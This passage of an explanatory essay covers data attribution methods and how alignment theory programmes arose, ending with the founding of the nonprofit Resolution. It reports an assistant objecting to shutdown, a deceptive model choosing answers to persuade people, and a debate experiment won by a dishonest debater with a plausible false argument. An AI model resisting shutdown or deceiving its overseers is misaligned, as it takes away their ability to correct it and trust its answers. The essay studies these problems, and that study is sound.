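The 4 gets a credit of 14 for its step, although a run without it ends almost as well because the 10 makes up most of the difference. The first-order figures are too high because the steps are very large. In tests on GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found that the first-order error in a step's payoff was generally below 10%.

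With enough memory, computing the first-order scores adds almost no time to ordinary training. But a developer has to choose the validation data before training starts, a limitation noted in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024). The formula also assumes plain SGD, as do the formulas of other methods that trace a training run. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) develops a version for Adam.

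### Choosing data by Shapley value

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the Pile and scored its text, and about 16% received negative values. Much of this text was noise, even though the Pile had already gone through several rounds of cleaning. Training on the remaining text lowered the loss faster and produced a better model. This is good evidence for scoring data by gradient products, but not for fair division, because the first-order score would be the same without Shapley's theory.

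Selecting data by its Shapley value can also fail. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of an example worth 10 and another example worth 4. The second copy adds nothing to the first, so the copies score 5 each and the other example scores 4. A developer who keeps the two highest scorers keeps both copies and gets a payoff of 10. Keeping one copy and the other example would give 14, and a random pair gives 12.7 on average. In 2024 Jiachen Wang and others proved that, without restrictions on the payoffs, selection by Data Shapley may do no better than chance. It works best when examples contribute almost independently, because a score averaged over many different subsets then still applies in the final selection.

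Deng and colleagues conclude that most methods based on retraining cannot be used directly on language models. They see more promise in dividing credit among a few large players, such as subject areas or copyright owners. This leaves far fewer groups to evaluate, since ten publishers form only 1,024.

### Is fair division the right question?

Efficiency, the requirement that shares add up to the total, is essential when dividing money. But an explanation has no fixed sum to distribute, and Bilodeau and colleagues consider this requirement one of the two causes of their negative result (the other is the distant baseline). Yongchan Kwon and James Zou dropped efficiency from their version of Data Shapley in 2022, arguing that its scores rarely determine payments and that developers often need only a ranking.

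Kumar and colleagues discuss a species of beetle that grows long wings if it is kept at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, the case has the same structure as the bakery example, so the temperature gets two thirds of the credit and each mutation gets a sixth. But people asked to explain the wings would prefer to name the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary.

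The shares are no better for predicting the effect of an intervention. In the bakery, removing Ben alone doesn't reduce earnings, but removing both Ben and Cem reduces them to zero. If the three instead earned 40, 10 and 10 independently, their Shapley values would be the same, but removing Ben would reduce earnings by 10. A developer who wants to know whether a behaviour will survive the removal of some data or features therefore has to test that removal or use a method designed to estimate its effect.

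Paying for training data is a question of fair division. Wang and colleagues found that a text contributed significantly to predicting even a complete rewrite of it on the same topic, and they argue that some owners deserve royalties even when a model's output doesn't closely resemble their work. But their method satisfies Shapley's axioms only for the payoffs it defines, which depend on the order of training. If the run in the table had used the 10 before the 4, the exact credit for the 4 would have been −1.6 instead of 14. A publisher's royalty could therefore depend on when the model trained on its text.

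## How the theories reached alignment research, and the dispute over importing more

Singular learning theory, influence functions and influence diagrams each entered alignment research through a few people. Some of those people are now trying to bring in theory on a much larger scale.

### How the theories crossed over

Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer, told AXRP that he began to take deep learning seriously after AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and an early paper on how networks improve with scale. He wanted to approach the field through the mathematics he knew, so he opened Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. He thought geometry couldn't possibly be useful for statistics and put the book away. He later returned to it and worked through it with a few students in Melbourne. At the time, hardly anyone was studying the theory outside Watanabe's circle,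 which was mostly in Japan.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then emailed Murfet to ask whether the theory was relevant to alignment. Murfet at first told him that he didn't think it was. He changed his mind partly because he had come to expect AI systems that could do his kind of mathematics for a few cents of electricity, which made it hard to continue work that might take decades to matter.

In a 2022 essay by Nate Soares, Murfet also found an alignment problem that looked geometric to him. Developers mostly try to make a model behave well by changing its training data. Some patterns in the data, such as arithmetic, explain so much of the world that a network may learn them more deeply than the good conduct developers add later. In an unfamiliar situation, the shallower patterns might break first, leaving a system that is still capable but no longer well behaved. Murfet hoped that geometric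 measures could distinguish deep patterns from shallow ones. He said on AXRP that this was a motivating story without much support yet.

By the middle of 2023 Murfet had sketched the approach that became developmental interpretability, by analogy with developmental biology. Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden developed it further, and a week of lectures that summer introduced the theory to alignment researchers. The alignment researchers gave Murfet's group a reason to apply its mathematics. Timaeus started later that year with a grant of $142,000.

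Influence functions needed computing power more than new mathematics. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, worked on them at Anthropic as a visiting researcher with his students Juhan Bae and Cem Anil. In *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) credits Bae's doctoral research for much of the groundwork and Nelson Elhage for the core infrastructure. Anthropic also wanted to explain why the assistant objected to being shut down. Asking the model more questions couldn't settle this, since a deceptive model might choose its answers to persuade people. Reconstructing the model's whole computation was far too ambitious. Using influence functions to trace the answer back to training data was a compromise between the two.

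Influence diagrams came into alignment research through a question about what an agent's goal gives it reason to do. Tom Everitt and others at DeepMind had published on that question in 2019. Ryan Carey had a medical degree and had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organisation, before he joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. He and Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group with researchers from Oxford and Toronto, in late 2020 according to FHI and in 2021 according to Carey's CV.

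Howard's diagrams and Pearl's causal models were already decades old, and combining them took little computing power. The Causal Incentives Working Group also wrote software for analysing the diagrams, and its members later proposed formal definitions of intention, deception and harm. By July 2023, the group had members at Google DeepMind and at universities in Britain, Spain and the United States (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*).

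### From Timaeus to Resolution

On 10 June 2026, Jacob Pfau and colleagues from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) joined people from Timaeus to launch a nonprofit called Sequent. Its founders include Murfet, Hoogland and Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist. Irving had earlier helped OpenAI and DeepMind establish training on human comparisons. He told 80,000 Hours that when he arrived at OpenAI in 2017, two colleagues had just tried this on language and it hadn't worked.

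Sequent changed its name to Resolution two weeks after the launch because a friend of the founders had started a company called Sequent a month before they started theirs. The new name refers to a method of proof in logic and to the resolution of singularities, the change of variables that Watanabe's theory depends on.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, then gave Resolution a grant of $160 million, over a thousand times Timaeus's first grant. The base sum is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation.

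Of the six theories, Resolution named only singular learning theory in its launch plan. Its other candidates include computational complexity theory, mechanism design (the economics of setting rules for self-interested players) and computational mechanics. The founders intend to pursue many candidates at once and don't claim that any is likely to succeed alone. They hope that partial successes will fill one another's gaps. For example, singular learning theory might show when in training to intervene, but deciding what behaviour to aim for would require a method for supervising powerful models.

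### What the founders want from theory

Resolution's main complaint about the AI companies is that their safety methods are reactive. A company finds bad behaviour, trains against it and tests again, without learning when the fix will fail. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders want reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations nobody can safely test.

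The most ambitious version is an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if training runs long enough on enough data. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can, rather than supply proofs for neural networks themselves. How much confidence the guarantees would justify despite the remaining gap is an open question.

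Theory can also be useful by showing that a method fails. One proposal for supervising systems that know more than people do is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI by having people debate physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to present a long, plausible, false argument in which neither debater could find the mistake. The dishonest debater could then say that the opponent would have pointed out any flaw.

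Irving thinks the same problem could affect any method in which models help to supervise stronger models, and nobody has a good solution. The example only partly supports his side, because experiments uncovered the problem before anyone described it mathematically.

### Steam engines and safety valves

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argues for theory by comparing AI with the steam engine. Engineers had improved engines by tinkering. After a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Hoogland likens the valves to the guardrails on today's models, and the pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Engineers still needed thermodynamics and the theory of gases to explain how heat and pressure behave under conditions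 they hadn't yet tried.

The history can also support the opposite conclusion. The committee's advice required no thermodynamics, which by Hoogland's own rough dating arrived two to five decades later. A sceptic could reasonably prefer to work on practical safety measures, such as better valves, until a theory arrives.

Hoogland's other argument, which doesn't depend on the analogy, is that two networks can behave identically on all the training data and still differ in deployment. This happened with the networks that classified brackets by nesting or by counting. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) conclude in *You Are What You Eat* that ordinary testing can't provide enough assurance for widely used general systems. They want a science of how structure in the data produces structure in the model. The argument establishes a limit of testing, but it doesn't show that any particular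 theory can do better.

Influence functions are a more concrete example of theory guiding experiments. Grosse and colleagues' finding about word order was only an estimate until others tested it by training. *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* recounts that Owain Evans and others fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts stated in one order. When they reversed the order, the model did essentially no better than chance. This matched the prediction, although the formula's original assumptions don't hold.

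### Has trial and error earned more trust?

Machine learning has advanced for decades mainly through experiment, and Irving concedes that this gives the companies a serious argument. He and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, already disagreed about it at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would generalise well as it grew. Irving expected a shift once models passed human ability, because all the available evidence would come from models below that level.

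Irving's distrust comes partly from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers had trained it to avoid racist answers, mostly using factual questions. After they added training on poetry, it still answered questions properly but readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that more capable ones should generalise better. Irving agreed that they probably do, but didn't think the improvement was large enough to rely on. Sparrow is too old to be much evidence about current models.

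A stronger argument is that safety failures may be harder to recover from than capability failures. Suppose trial and error fails 20% of the time, both at making a system capable and at making it safe. Developers will notice if the system is weak and try again, but they may not get another attempt if a superintelligent system turns out to be unsafe. The argument relies on Irving's premise that the dangerous failures will appear only beyond human level. If they appear earlier and in milder forms, developers can learn from them through trial and error.

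### Prestige and evidence

Difficult mathematics can attract people for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. Murfet joked on AXRP that Watanabe's book seemed designed to "nerd-snipe" him, or distract him with an irresistible problem. He thought it had been fair in 2023 to suspect that the whole programme was doing the same to people, since so many questions about the link between Bayesian learning and SGD were open. The host, Daniel Filan, recalled that within months the theory went from one man's odd interest to something everyone seemed to think was the key to alignment.

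The evidence at that point was thin. Timaeus's founders thought the strongest criticism of their programme was that nobody knew how common phase transitions were in training, or whether they were a good target for alignment work. A critic replied that even this conceded too much, because an S-shaped loss curve is easy to find but doesn't show a phase transition in the physicist's sense. A defender of the programme answered that Bayesian phase transitions had been found only in toy models, though he was reasonably confident that they occurred in larger ones.

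Skalse and Vaintrob have also questioned how much the theory explains about real networks. Hoogland answers such doubts by treating Bayesian learning as an idealised model of training, from which researchers can derive predictions to test on networks trained by SGD. This procedure is sound, provided researchers also check whether a simpler theory makes the same predictions.

Simpler tools have done well in several comparisons with theory-based ones. For example, keyword search did well at retrieving facts. A developer who only wants to clean a dataset has little reason to care about the inverse Hessian. Theory is still useful for checking the tools, and the exact learning coefficients of linear networks were useful for testing samplers.

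### Can theory arrive in time?

Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years. He told 80,000 Hours that, on that schedule, a theory that needs decades of deep mathematics would come too late. Resolution also acknowledges that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale.

He answers that the field may not need deep mathematics. Few people have tried to find good definitions, so some useful ones may be simple and quick to discover. He would like a toy model of how companies now train AI, in which a model learns from human text, generates new data, trains on that data and repeats the process. The toy model would have to reproduce known oddities such as *subliminal learning*, in which one model's preference for owls passes to another model trained on lists of numbers that the first generated.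 Researchers could then use it to compare training methods with few resources. Resolution plans to study the bundles of correlated traits, or *personas*, that may explain such effects.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), another theory group, reports that its own progress has sped up. It says that work on concrete technical problems has clarified its broader aims, and that the clearer aims have led to further technical progress. ARC is describing progress within its research programme, which isn't yet evidence that the results make models safer.

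Not everyone at the AI companies objects to Resolution. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed its launch in *Import AI 461*. He thinks companies can roughly manage the failures of today's models by monitoring them, but he wants better methods before AI systems begin to build their successors. He also values an independent group that can raise the alarm. But experienced researchers are scarce, and Resolution admits that its hiring may worsen the shortage for other small groups.

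### Automation and the price of a proof

The founders hope to speed up research mainly through automation. A computer can check a proof, so AI systems can be trained to prove theorems with a clear signal of success, and they are already good at it. Resolution cites AI's recent refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. People would choose the definitions and models, and AI systems would propose conjectures and then prove them or find counterexamples. Theory would then take less effort. The founders also make the strong claim that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", since proofs would let researchers discard bad ideas in a way that purely experimental research can't.

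Irving and Pfau had helped write the most detailed case for caution, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), only a month before the launch. The paper distinguishes *crisp* tasks, such as proving a stated theorem, from *fuzzy* ones, such as judging what a result implies about a real system. Crisp tasks take little effort once automated. But much of the difficulty in using a borrowed theory is fuzzy, because someone has to judge whether its assumptions fit the network, and a proof checker will accept a correct theorem even if they don't.

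Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in automated research to be harder to catch than human errors. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems that share weights and training data may also make the same mistake many times. Suppose five studies support a claim that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If all five depend on one doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 10%. If safety assessors mistook the second case for the first, a company could release a dangerous system with great confidence, even if no AI had tried to deceive anyone.

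*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that the same difficulties slow down other valuable research, so companies will work hard to solve them. But it warns that the solutions may come too late, and that some alignment research may be unusually hard to judge. Resolution plans to test its theorems and experiments against each other, and to have models from different families check one another's work. Its founders say they are not confident that this will be enough in time.
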